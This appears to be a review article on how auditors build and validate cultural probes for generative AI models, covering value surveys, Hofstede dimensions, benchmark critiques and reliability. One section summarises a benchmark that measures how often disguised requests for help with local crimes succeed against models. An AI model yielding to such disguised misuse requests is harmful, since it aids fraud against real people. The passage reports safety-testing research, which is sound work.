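# Standardised Cultural Probes for Auditing Generative AI: How They Are Built, Whether They Are Valid, and What Handcrafted Sets Miss

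## What a cultural probe is and how an audit uses it

A cultural probe is a fixed question or request that an auditor gives a generative AI model to find out which culture's facts, values or imagery the output reflects. A generative model is a computer program that produces new text or pictures in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of existing text and images, and its output follows the patterns in that material, including patterns that belong to some places more than others. If a prompt asks for a story about a wedding but doesn't say where it takes place, the model uses those patterns to fill in the clothes, the food and the guests' names. Models do this for many people. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, puts that product's user base alone at over a billion.

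Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically against standards set in advance. A company can audit its own system, or outsiders can do it. Outsiders often see only the model's output, which is enough to run a probe. Unlike financial audits, which have accounting rules, cultural audits often have no set standard. For example, no rule sets what share of the dinners a model invents should be Nigerian. Cultural auditors therefore mostly compare one model with another, or a model's answers with people's answers to a survey.

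The word "probe" has two other uses in neighbouring fields. In *Cultural Probes*, Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti (1999) used it for packages of maps, postcards, disposable cameras and diaries that they gave to elderly people in Oslo, in the Bijlmer near Amsterdam and in the Tuscan village of Peccioli. They were designers who wanted "inspirational data" rather than a controlled method, so their kits are close to the opposite of a standardised test. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal activity, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) trained such classifiers on 18 open models to predict which of ten cultures an item of mythology came from. Success shows that the information is present in the network, but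 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the model may not depend on it when it answers. An auditor's probe is a prompt, and the auditor examines only the model's answer, not its internal activity.

### An audit from start to finish

Deciding what to measure is the easiest step for an auditor to skip. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a scheme from the social sciences that distinguishes the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that turns the definition into numbers, and the numbers themselves. Suppose the broad idea is that a chatbot is "too Western". A testable definition would be the share of European and North American dishes among the meals it describes when the prompt names no country. Wallach and colleagues want people to debate such definitions before anyone writes code, because once these choices are in a scoring script, hardly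 anyone except engineers can examine them.

Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, apply the same approach to culture. They start from a capability, break it into indicators that an observer could check, and write probes for each indicator. One capability is fitting an answer to its social setting, and one of its indicators is "norm adherence". In a matching probe, the model is told that a guest at a Brazilian dinner party left food on his plate and is asked whether that was acceptable.

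Many auditors then place each probe in a carrier prompt, which is wording meant to be neutral that stays the same for every probe. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, wrote 200 probes about individualism and deference to authority. Their example carrier introduces a scenario, asks "What is the best course of action?" and requests an explanation. This wording is not entirely neutral, because it presupposes one best course and pushes a model towards a verdict when it might otherwise have described what different families do.

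Next the auditor collects answers. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Audits differ widely in how many answers they collect and how much chance they allow. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEval*, collected 500 answers per model for each combination of language, topic and country. Fenech-Borg and colleagues collected one answer per probe at a temperature of 0.7. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, switched chance off. Answers may also depend on how the auditor reaches the model. Researchers usually send probes through a programming interface, whereas most people use a chat product, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* points to layers of moderation and system settings that differ between the two.

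Scoring can be as simple as checking a letter against the gold answer, which the scoring rule counts as correct. Free-text answers need human raters, a database of facts or a judge model, which is a second AI model that grades the first. Arif and colleagues used two judge models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. Each judge received the documented custom and labelled every answer aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with it. Human annotators gave the same label as the judges about 86 per cent of the time, and the judges were stricter than the annotators.

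The last step is to compare models or cultures. Without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, a reader cannot tell a cultural difference from noise. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks on a wide range of subjects, and found that only 16.0 per cent used such methods to compare results.

The instrument consists of the probes, the carrier prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. Changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same.

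### One dinner, three kinds of probe

Take an invented topic, a family dinner, and suppose that an auditor wants to know what a model makes of it.

One kind of probe is a question about values, such as "How important is it that the youngest at the table wait until the eldest has begun to eat? Answer from 1, not important, to 5, very important." There is no right answer. The number shows which way the model leans when it has to take a position, and if people in many countries have answered the same question in a survey, the auditor can look up whose answers the model's resembles. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) this way, including Llama 3.3 70B, with items from international value surveys. With no nationality in the prompt, all five fell in one fairly small region of a map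 on which the surveyed countries were widely spread. When a model was prompted to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved closer to that country's but did not fully match them.

A model's rating on a five-point scale is limited evidence of how it would behave. The auditor doesn't learn whether the model would suggest serving a grandmother before the children if a user asked for help planning her birthday. The score also means little without human answers to compare it with. If no survey has asked people about waiting for the eldest, the auditor can't say whether a score of 4 is close to what people think.

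The auditor could instead ask something with a correct answer: "A guest at a family dinner in China leaves a little food on the plate. Will the hosts more likely take this as a sign that there was plenty, or as a sign that the guest disliked the meal?" Dev and colleagues list leaving food as polite in China, where it signals abundance, and as possibly rude in the United States or Japan, so the gold answer is "plenty". This probe tests whether the model can identify a documented custom when asked about it directly. Scoring is easy, and two auditors will agree on the result. The drawback is that one gold answer covers the whole country, so the probe would treat a family in Chengdu that finishes everything on the plate as wrong about its own custom.

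A correct choice is also weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than it seems. Arif and colleagues built 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries and gave each one to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, both as a choice between two options and as an open request for advice. With the country named, the models chose the documented behaviour in 76 to 87 per cent of cases but produced it in their open advice in only 58 to 75 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because random guessing is right half the time on a two-way choice but far less often in free text. When the researchers removed the country, the models still chose the documented option 70 to 78 per cent of the time, although nothing in the prompt indicated whose custom was at issue. Naming the country added only 6 to 11 points, so the models seem to get most of their correct answers by picking the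 option that is more plausible in general.

An auditor can also use a prompt that names no country and asks for no opinion, such as "Write a short text about a family having dinner." The prompt doesn't specify the food or any other cultural detail, so the culture reflected in the output is the model's default culture. Zhao and colleagues use a prompt like this, which asks for about fifty words on "a person having dinner", alongside one version that names a country and another that gives only a first name, such as Juan. They then use GPT-4o-mini to identify the dishes in the output and look up each dish's country of origin in Wikidata, a public database, where one is listed.

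The open request comes closest to ordinary use and is the hardest of the three to interpret. An answer like soup doesn't point to any particular culture, and an auditor who gets a run of roast chickens can't tell whether the model has little information about other cuisines or doesn't use it unprompted. Arif and colleagues could separate these two explanations. When they asked for free advice and named no country, the answers matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the rest. When the prompt named the country, the gap shrank to between 7 and 9 points, so the models had more of the missing customs available than their defaults suggested. The default may also vary by subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. For time, death and freedom, it found cases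 where the unprompted metaphors were closer to the American ones than to another culture's, but elsewhere it found the reverse, and it concluded that the default "does not consistently privilege a single cultural worldview".

### What a fixed wording costs

Auditors call an instrument standardised when they give it to every model in the same way and score every answer by the same rule. If two models get identical questions, differences in their scores can't come from the questions. An auditor who improvises can follow up on an odd answer but loses this advantage. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser workflow in which a person explores prompts that might bring out harmful output, then inspects and reports the results, with AI agents helping at each step.

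Someone has to choose the fixed wording, though, and it may suit some cultures better than others. "Family dinner" suggests an evening meal with parents and children. In a household that eats its main meal at midday, or with three generations and a neighbour, the phrase refers to a less important meal or leaves out some of the people at the table. A translator then has to choose the wording again in each language.

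Zhao and colleagues, who worked in 13 languages, took more care over this than most. Native speakers reviewed every template, and the Spanish reviewers came from both Europe and Latin America. In Turkish, the team rebuilt the sentences so that a country's name would fit grammatically. In pilot runs, Mistral often replied in English to prompts in other languages, and Qwen replied in Chinese up to 80 per cent of the time, so the team added an instruction about language for those two models only. This was sensible, but it meant that the two models no longer received quite the same prompts as the others. The team had also hoped to include Hausa and Yoruba but dropped both because the open models wrote such poor text in them, which made the comparison cleaner but left out speakers whom those models serve badly.

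A probe with identical wording may not be the same question for every group. Psychologists call the stronger condition measurement invariance, which requires a probe to relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group compared.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when the auditor repeats the measurement or rewords the question without changing its meaning. Suppose a model answers the question about waiting for the eldest with a 4 in 60 of 100 runs and a 2 in the other 40. An auditor who asks once will report either respect for age or indifference to it, depending on luck. The average is 3.2, and a second batch of 100 would usually average within about 0.3 of that. If the auditor then changes "wait until the eldest has begun" to "let the eldest begin first" and the average drops to 2.4, more sampling will not help, because the score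 depends on the phrasing. Bean and colleagues note that language models are known to be sensitive to minor variations in prompts. This is also why one answer per probe is weak evidence. Fenech-Borg and colleagues had 100 probes for each of their two dimensions, which steadies the totals, but a single run cannot show how much any one answer would have changed on a second try.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Even a perfectly reliable score can lack it. For example, a model might answer the open request with spaghetti in 480 of 500 runs. If the scoring rule assigns each dish to its country of origin, the audit will find a strong Italian default, and repeating it a week later will give the same result. But families in Ohio also eat spaghetti. If the rest of the text has a yellow school bus outside and a father called Mike, the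 rule has measured the recipe's origin instead of the household's culture.

An auditor can check a score by measuring the same thing in other ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements for such checks. Measures of one concept should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less well with measures of other concepts (discriminant validity). For the dinner, the auditor could score the family members' names and the objects in the room separately from the food. If those suggest the American Midwest while the food suggests Italy, the food score is doubtful. The auditor could also test whether the score rises simply because a model writes longer texts and mentions more dishes.

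Many benchmark papers omit such checks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument valid in one context may fail in another, so anyone who reuses it has to check it again. For example, a rule that counts dishes may separate Japanese from Mexican dinners quite well but be useless for telling an Italian household from an Italian-American one. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the auditor meant by culture.

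## Deciding what counts as culture

An auditor who suspects that the dinners a chatbot describes are "too Western" has to decide which parts of a dinner to count. Dishes are easy to count, but who serves whom and whether anyone prays before eating are harder. An auditor who leaves these out will miss any problems with them, no matter how many probes the instrument contains.

### From an idea to a list of probes

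In March 2026, Dev and colleagues at Google published a detailed scheme for drawing up such a list. They divide culture into three domains: what people produce, what they do, and what they know or value. Each domain contains topics, and each topic contains facets. For example, the behaviour domain includes the topic "events", whose facets include weddings, festivals and funerals. The team offers its 13 topics as illustrations rather than a complete inventory.

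To build the list, the researchers collected the cultural elements that existing machine-learning benchmarks tested, grouped them, and used a language model to suggest more. They also read anthropology, sociology and linguistics, then merged the two results. A subject that earlier benchmarks had ignored could therefore enter only through the reading or the model's suggestions. Neither family nor work has its own topic. A family dinner would fall partly under cuisine and partly under norms, and it isn't obvious which topic would cover which relatives attend.

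Besides choosing the probes' topics, the team named three capabilities a model should show in responding to them. Cultural sensing means noticing that the answer to "How should I address a professor?" depends on culture, whereas the area of a circle doesn't. Cultural scoping means working out which culture is relevant, or recognising that the prompt leaves it open. Cultural fluency means giving a good answer, which requires accurate knowledge, attention to variety within a culture, and a manner that suits the social situation.

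Eleven indicators, each with an example probe, make these capabilities observable. One probe, "Describe a typical breakfast in India", tests whether a model mentions both the idli of the south and the parathas of the north. A model that describes only idli fails this indicator, even if its facts are right. Whether an answer is good or bad therefore depends on which indicator the auditor chooses.

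Dev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt. A diagnostic prompt isolates one piece of knowledge, such as the kinship terms of a particular South Asian community, and must be worded to stop the model from falling back on Western ones. A naturalistic prompt describes a situation for the model to respond to. An auditor testing politeness, for example, would describe a socially awkward moment without asking for a polite reply. Diagnostic answers are easier to check against a record, while naturalistic ones usually need human raters. If all the raters come from the dominant group, a model can look fluent just by meeting that group's expectations.

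The scheme lets developers weight the indicators to suit a product. A company launching a model in a single country, for instance, might give little weight to global diversity. That is reasonable engineering, but it means two companies could publish "cultural intelligence" scores that have little in common. The team also warns that rewarding a model for following existing norms can reinforce an oppressive status quo. It proposes writing the norms down so that builders can override the harmful ones, which leaves the builders to decide which norms are harmful. The paper sets out a plan and reports no model scores, so we don't yet know whether scores on the eleven indicators would correlate.

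### Four framings and six faults

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, started from existing benchmarks and worked out what their makers had taken culture to be. They describe four framings:

- Knowledge: culture is a body of facts and traditions that a model can recall. BLEnD and CulturalBench, two sets of questions with correct answers, belong here.
- Preference: culture is a set of shared attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or pooled judgements.
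- Dynamics: culture is something people do with each other in a particular setting. One example is CuLEmo, which tests how models recognise emotions across cultures.
- Bias: culture shows up as stereotypes in a model's output. The benchmarks here, such as BBQ, mostly concern race, gender or class, so their results say little about whose customs a model knows.

Each framing would turn the example of the guest who leaves food on the plate into a different test. An auditor studying knowledge would check whether the model can identify what the gesture signals in China. One studying preference would ask the model to rate its approval of the gesture and compare the answer with a survey. One studying dynamics might have the model play a host who offers a second helping, then see how it responds when the guest refuses. One studying bias could check whether rude guests in the model's stories repeatedly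 come from the same country. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that most prominent benchmarks rely on the knowledge and preference framings.

They handpicked the 20 benchmarks they analysed (their table lists 21) and don't claim that the selection is representative. It can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is in the field. They identify six faults:

| Fault | Benchmark | What goes wrong |
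|---|---|---|
| Relying on a few online platforms | Social Chemistry 101, on everyday social norms | The material carries over the biases of Reddit's communities |
| Treating countries as cultures | CDEval, on six dimensions of cultural values | National groups hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences |
| Letting a few annotators represent a group | SeaExam, on Southeast Asia | One label covers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand |
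| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | MoralBench, on ethical dilemmas | Scores rest on a theory that researchers built from Western, educated samples |
| Assuming that people agree | Social Chemistry 101 | Annotators gave varied reasons, but the most common answer became the correct one |
| Removing context | CulturalAtlas, on norms by country | Customs become trivia, without their history or politics |

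AlKhamissi and colleagues find platform bias in 20 of the 21 benchmarks in their table, including CulturalBench, although people wrote and verified its questions. A fault this common doesn't help an auditor choose between benchmarks. Their criticism of assumed agreement is more useful because it suggests something to change. If 55 of 100 annotators call a gesture rude and 45 don't, a majority vote makes "rude" the gold answer. A model that says opinions are divided then loses the point, even though it has described the group more accurately. The researchers want benchmarks to record such disagreements as data.

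### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

The second fault in the table has drawn the most theoretical attention. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. It found that 36 per cent used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures, and 28 per cent conceded that their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

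Zhou and colleagues prefer a view from sociolinguistics, in which people create culture as they interact. In their example, Lupe and Patricia are Latina high-school students in rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia replies in English that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough to use. The two are arguing over who counts as properly Mexican, and a dataset that gave both the same nationality label would not record that disagreement.

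They also object to datasets that researchers build by mining online discussion for statements of the form "in this group, people believe that". They argue that such mining can only collect stereotypes. Their example is the American Midwest, where people call fizzy drinks "pop". That habit is Midwestern, but the remark that Midwesterners have it is a separate piece of culture, which belongs to whoever makes the remark. Mining collects the remarks, so it misses every habit that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

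"Stereotype" here is a technical term for something about a group that people comment on, and it can be true, as it is for "pop". The argument therefore shows that mined data is lopsided, not that it is false. It does not apply directly to questions that local people write themselves, though asking them for their country's distinctive customs probably invites the same kind of material.

The usual reply is that researchers use countries because the surveys they compare models with report answers by country. The critics partly agree. Zhou and colleagues describe nationality and surveys as tractable ways to cover many cultures, and AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several. The country is the right unit for some probes, since a law on blasphemy or photography applies up to the border.

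However, the reply applies to less of the field than one might expect. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) classified 378 papers and found that 72.8 per cent used language as the main stand-in for culture, while only 22.2 per cent used a country or region. Value surveys were also among the less common sources for the datasets. Most of these researchers were therefore not choosing countries to match survey data. Language is also at least as coarse a stand-in as country, since a single set of Spanish probes treats Madrid and Mexico City as one culture.

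Zhou and colleagues suggest borrowing localisation from the software industry, where a company adapts a particular product for a particular audience. They point out that for a healthcare chatbot, it may be more useful to divide users by medical literacy than by nationality. An auditor who followed this advice would make narrower claims, for example that a recipe assistant suggests suitable ingredient substitutes to Tamil cooks in Chennai. Such a claim is much easier to check than the claim that the assistant is "culturally competent", but it can't be ranked against the result for a chatbot in a German clinic.

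### What people in nine countries named

So far, researchers have decided which parts of culture matter. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares what people consider important in their own culture with what models mention about it. It uses answers from nine of the 13 countries in an earlier survey of 5,629 people: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The survey asked people to describe, in their own words, the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets that the team adapted from the vocabulary of Dev and colleagues.

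Architecture and physical spaces received 45 per cent of the labels on average, ranging from 32 per cent in Brazil to 56 per cent in Japan. Customs came next with 14 per cent, then cuisine and values with about 7 per cent each. The shares differed widely between countries, with cuisine making up 14 per cent of the French labels and 1 per cent of the Indian ones.

For the model side of the comparison, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 85 prompt templates about a country's culture. They ran each template five times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave 425 answers per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then identified the facets mentioned in each answer. The models spread their mentions much more evenly than people did. If a model mentioned all 11 facets equally often, each would account for about 9 per cent of its mentions, 36 points below the human average for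 architecture. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also matched people less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend.

Much of the gap may come from how the study collected and scored answers. A person who answers in one line names two or three things, while a model that writes several paragraphs touches on most of the facets, and a passing mention counts as much as a full paragraph. The questions also differed. People said what mattered to them, while the models responded to tasks such as travel enquiries. The team acknowledges both points and defends the difference in questions as a deliberate choice to test realistic requests.

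The researchers put more weight on the correlation of about 0.97 between the three models' errors, which they read as a sign of a bias that the models share through their training. But they calculated each model's errors by subtracting the same human figures from that model's shares. If the models' shares are all fairly even, the errors are mostly the human figures with the sign reversed, and they would correlate strongly even if the models had little else in common.

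People could answer the survey freely, but their answers could count only as facets on the list, and the labels raise a doubt about the human results. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, and Gemini labelled the answer as architecture. A Japanese respondent's answer listed shrines, temples, the Obon festival and visits to graves, and was labelled as architecture, events, customs and values, but not as religious rituals. Team members checked 258 labelled answers and judged 97 per cent of the labels accurate, but they checked only whether each label fitted, not whether any were missing. Some of the 45 per cent for architecture may well be religion.

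### Telling cultural awareness from other abilities

A cultural test also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores shouldn't simply track some other ability. If the test ranked models in exactly the same order as a general safety test, an auditor would have little reason to think it measured anything cultural.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same models a safety test and a cultural test for each of ten countries, using one main language per country. The safety test consists of disguised requests for help with local crimes, such as a fraud involving jeonse, the large lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay. Its score is the share of these attacks that succeed. In the cultural test, a user doing an ordinary task is about to break a custom without realising it. In Türkiye, for example, the user plans to throw away bread, which people there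 consider disrespectful. The score is the share of relevant answers in which the model notices the problem. Two native speakers per country chose the final items.

Choi and colleagues report that resistance to misuse and cultural awareness do not always go together. Across ten leading models, the correlation between successful attacks and cultural awareness was −0.74, so models that resisted misuse better also tended to detect more cultural problems. However, the researchers explain that three open-weight models largely drive this figure. Two of them did very badly on both tests. Attacks succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time against Llama-4-Maverick and 98.8 per cent against Mistral-Large-3, and both models detected fewer than 15 per cent of the cultural problems. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was only −0.27 and not statistically significant.

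Seven models are too few to establish that the two abilities are separate, because a correlation of −0.27 from seven cases is, by a standard calculation, compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and +0.6. The results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest cultural awareness of the ten, at 76.1 per cent, yet 43.4 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected slightly fewer cultural problems, 68.2 per cent, but only 2.8 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Grok 4.20 resisted misuse better than Gemini but detected just 25.4 per cent of the cultural problems, so an auditor who predicted its cultural awareness from its safety score would have been badly wrong.

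The awareness score may still measure something besides culture. A model earns the point by warning or correcting the user, so a model that readily interrupts people has an advantage over one that has learned the custom but does the task without comment.

Choi and colleagues found a clearer case of a score measuring the wrong thing among 27 models built for particular countries. Only 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French–English model, but it also scored near chance on a test of general knowledge. Several of the local models with low attack success rates often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies, so they were safe partly because they hadn't followed the request. To keep this problem out of the cultural score, the team counted only relevant answers.

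The same paper shows that results depend heavily on the form of the probe. The ten leading models noticed a planned breach of custom 83.2 per cent of the time on average when it was the whole of a short message, but 49.9 per cent of the time when the same customs were embedded in longer tasks. The rate fell for every model. Arif and colleagues found a similar gap, but part of theirs was explained by guessing between two options, which wasn't possible here.

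### Where the datasets are

Checks like this need scores for more than one ability, which few researchers collect. Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed the literature and sorted it into nine cultural capabilities, including translation, knowledge, and matching how people answer value surveys. Of the papers that proposed a new evaluation method, 94 per cent addressed only one capability.

Of the surveyed papers, 320 contributed datasets, which are heavily concentrated on a few topics. More than 100 concern cultural knowledge, over 60 concern safety and harm, and over 50 concern whether a model behaves in line with a culture's values. The image and video datasets cover food, clothing and landmarks well. Gestures, tone of voice and the ways people reach a shared understanding in conversation have received much less attention, so auditors will find few ready-made probes for them.

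The choice of groups is uneven too. Among papers that used language as the stand-in for culture and covered at most ten groups, over half included English and about a third included Chinese. Only nine of the 113 languages appeared 20 or more times. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend putting more effort into improving models and less into building datasets, since each of the three crowded areas has fewer than 20 papers on improvement. That advice suits cultural knowledge better than gesture, where an auditor would still have to write most of the probes. The survey drew mainly on one archive of computational linguistics papers, up to 2025, so it may undercount work on images from other fields.

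## Value questions and the noise in the answers

To audit a model's values, auditors need human answers to compare with its own, so many take their questions from existing surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version September 2024) used this method to test five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Much of the later work copies the method or criticises it.

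### Placing a model on the cultural map

Before language models existed, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the map to compare countries, using ten questions from international value surveys. Eight ask people how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how proud they are of their nationality, and how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. The other two ask them to choose the most important goals for their country from a list of four, and up to five qualities that children should learn at home.

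Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from the survey answers of 393,536 people, collected between 2005 and 2022. They put all ten answers on a common scale by measuring each one's distance from the average answer. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers on which people differ most. If people who find abortion justifiable also tend to sign petitions, for example, one weighted sum can capture much of both answers. The two sums on which people differed most became the axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. Averaging respondents' scores on these two axes by country gave each country its position. They excluded five countries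 where at least one question had no valid answers, which left 107.

To place a model, the team asked it the same ten questions after a carrier prompt: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The model could reply only with a number or an option. The team used the weights it had found for people to turn the model's ten answers into a point on the map, then measured the straight-line distance from that point to each country. It set the temperature to zero and asked each question once under each of ten versions of the carrier prompt, which replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". A model's position is the average over the ten versions, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before the team could test more than one.

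All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt named a country of birth and residence, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. For 29 per cent of countries, however, the distance stayed the same or grew. When GPT-4o was asked to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

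These positions are easy to overinterpret. The two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so two models can share a position and still disagree on several questions. The prompt also asked for the answers of an average human being, and the average respondent sits near the centre of the map. A position beside Finland is therefore a wrong answer to the prompt, whatever the model's values are. Tao and colleagues add that their ten synonyms are not a comprehensive test of wording.

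### The Cultural Probe Dataset

Many other auditors use the six dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose questionnaire has 24 questions and gives each country a score on every dimension:

- Power distance: how far people accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism or collectivism: whether people put their own goals or their group first.
- Masculinity or femininity: whether a society prizes competition and achievement or care and quality of life.
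- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people are with unclear situations.
- Long-term or short-term orientation: whether people plan for the future or attend more to tradition and present obligations.
- Indulgence or restraint: how freely people satisfy their desires.

The Cultural Probe Dataset, by Fenech-Borg and colleagues, contains 200 probes of three types, covering the first two of these dimensions. In a value dilemma, the model must choose between two options. For example, Meiling, a software engineer, can lead a project that might define her career, but her team needs her help to meet a deadline. In a scenario judgement, the model gives an opinion on someone's conduct, such as a junior employee openly challenging a manager in a meeting. In a stereotype association, the model completes a sentence, such as "In a successful company, the leader is most respected for their ___." "Innovative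 ideas" would count towards low power distance and "unquestionable authority" towards high.

The team compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. GPT-4 recommended that Meiling protect most of her time for her own project, while ERNIE Bot recommended that she help the team. The researchers calculated an alignment index from 0 to 1, which compares a model's score with Hofstede's figures for a country. For individualism, GPT-4 scored 0.91 against the United States and 0.45 against China, while ERNIE Bot scored 0.48 and 0.85. The pattern was similar for power distance.

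Dilemmas produced the strongest scores. GPT-4's average distance from zero was 1.35 on dilemmas, 1.14 on scenario judgements and 0.89 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, and ERNIE Bot's scores followed the same order. The team concludes that forcing a model into a conflict of values reveals its priorities best. But a question that demands one side or the other will push scores away from zero even if the model leans only slightly, so larger scores don't necessarily measure its values more accurately.

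Nobody put the 200 probes to people, so we don't know what Americans or Chinese employees would tell Meiling to do, or whether the two groups would differ. The index instead uses Hofstede's national scores, which come from different questions and average over everyone in a country. It also compares answers with only two countries. Several others combine high individualism with low power distance, and GPT-4's answers might match one of them better than they match the United States. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* partly addresses the lack of human data. It presents five workplace scenarios for each of Hofstede's dimensions and 1,718 sessions in which people rated the answers of five models, but those people didn't supply answers of their own.

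The researchers had only one answer per probe, so they also can't tell how often GPT-4 would have sent Meiling back to her team. Their significance test does give good evidence that the two models differ by more than chance on these probes (p < 0.001).

### Why the comparison does not isolate training data

Fenech-Borg and colleagues call the difference a "cultural gene" that models inherit from the text they learn from. But GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot differ in more than their text. Different companies built them and released them under different laws. They also had different later training, in which human raters or written rules reward some answers over others. Any of these differences could produce the answer that Meiling should help her team. With only one model from each country, the comparison can't separate these causes, however many probes it uses. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han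 and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with ErnieBot again, which can show whether the difference persists but not what causes it. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models on different text, then give both the same later training.

A difference between two OpenAI models hints that later training affects their answers. On the cultural map, GPT-3 was close to the global average between traditional and secular values, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced training from human feedback between the two models, but they can only speculate that this caused the shift. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation, cites earlier work in which Chinese and American models grouped more by later training method than by nationality.

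A larger comparison also did not find that American models express American values and Chinese models express Chinese ones. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's 24 questions to five American and five Chinese models. Each model answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China, and they matched the United States better than the American models did. This tests the "cultural gene" only indirectly, because it measures how well a model simulates a person from a given country rather than how it answers by default. Still, a model trained on a lot of Chinese text ought to simulate an average Chinese person fairly well.

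Sukiennik and colleagues noticed that the models gave moderate answers for almost every country, so a country with moderate scores, such as India, would look well matched by accident. To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. If the distance and the error are measured in the same way, a model that always gave the global average would score exactly 1. The United States scored 1.99, and Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored slightly above 1. The other 15 countries, including China at 0.87, scored below 1, so for most countries the models were less accurate than the global average would have been.

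### Changing the format and keeping the model

Tao and colleagues changed little except a few words in the carrier prompt. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed much more to test whether a model's cultural position is stable, whether its position on some dimensions predicts its position on the others, and whether a prompt can steer it to a chosen culture. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature zero and with three runs per question.

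Their first test of stability used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point answer scale. They listed the options from most to least or from least to most, and asked for either a number or the words of the option. Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's average answer by more than that. Format can therefore hide a national difference. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but they didn't measure by how much, so the result doesn't show that models are less steady than people.

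The second test measured models' preferences between job applicants instead of asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote the applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Khan and colleagues used 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and varied four things: whether models compared the letters or rated them separately, whether they had to give an explanation first, how many points the scale had, and whether they answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 13 produced a statistically significant difference at the 1 per cent level. Requiring an explanation shifted preferences on long-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to +1, while none of the four changes shifted preferences on power distance by more than about 0.1.

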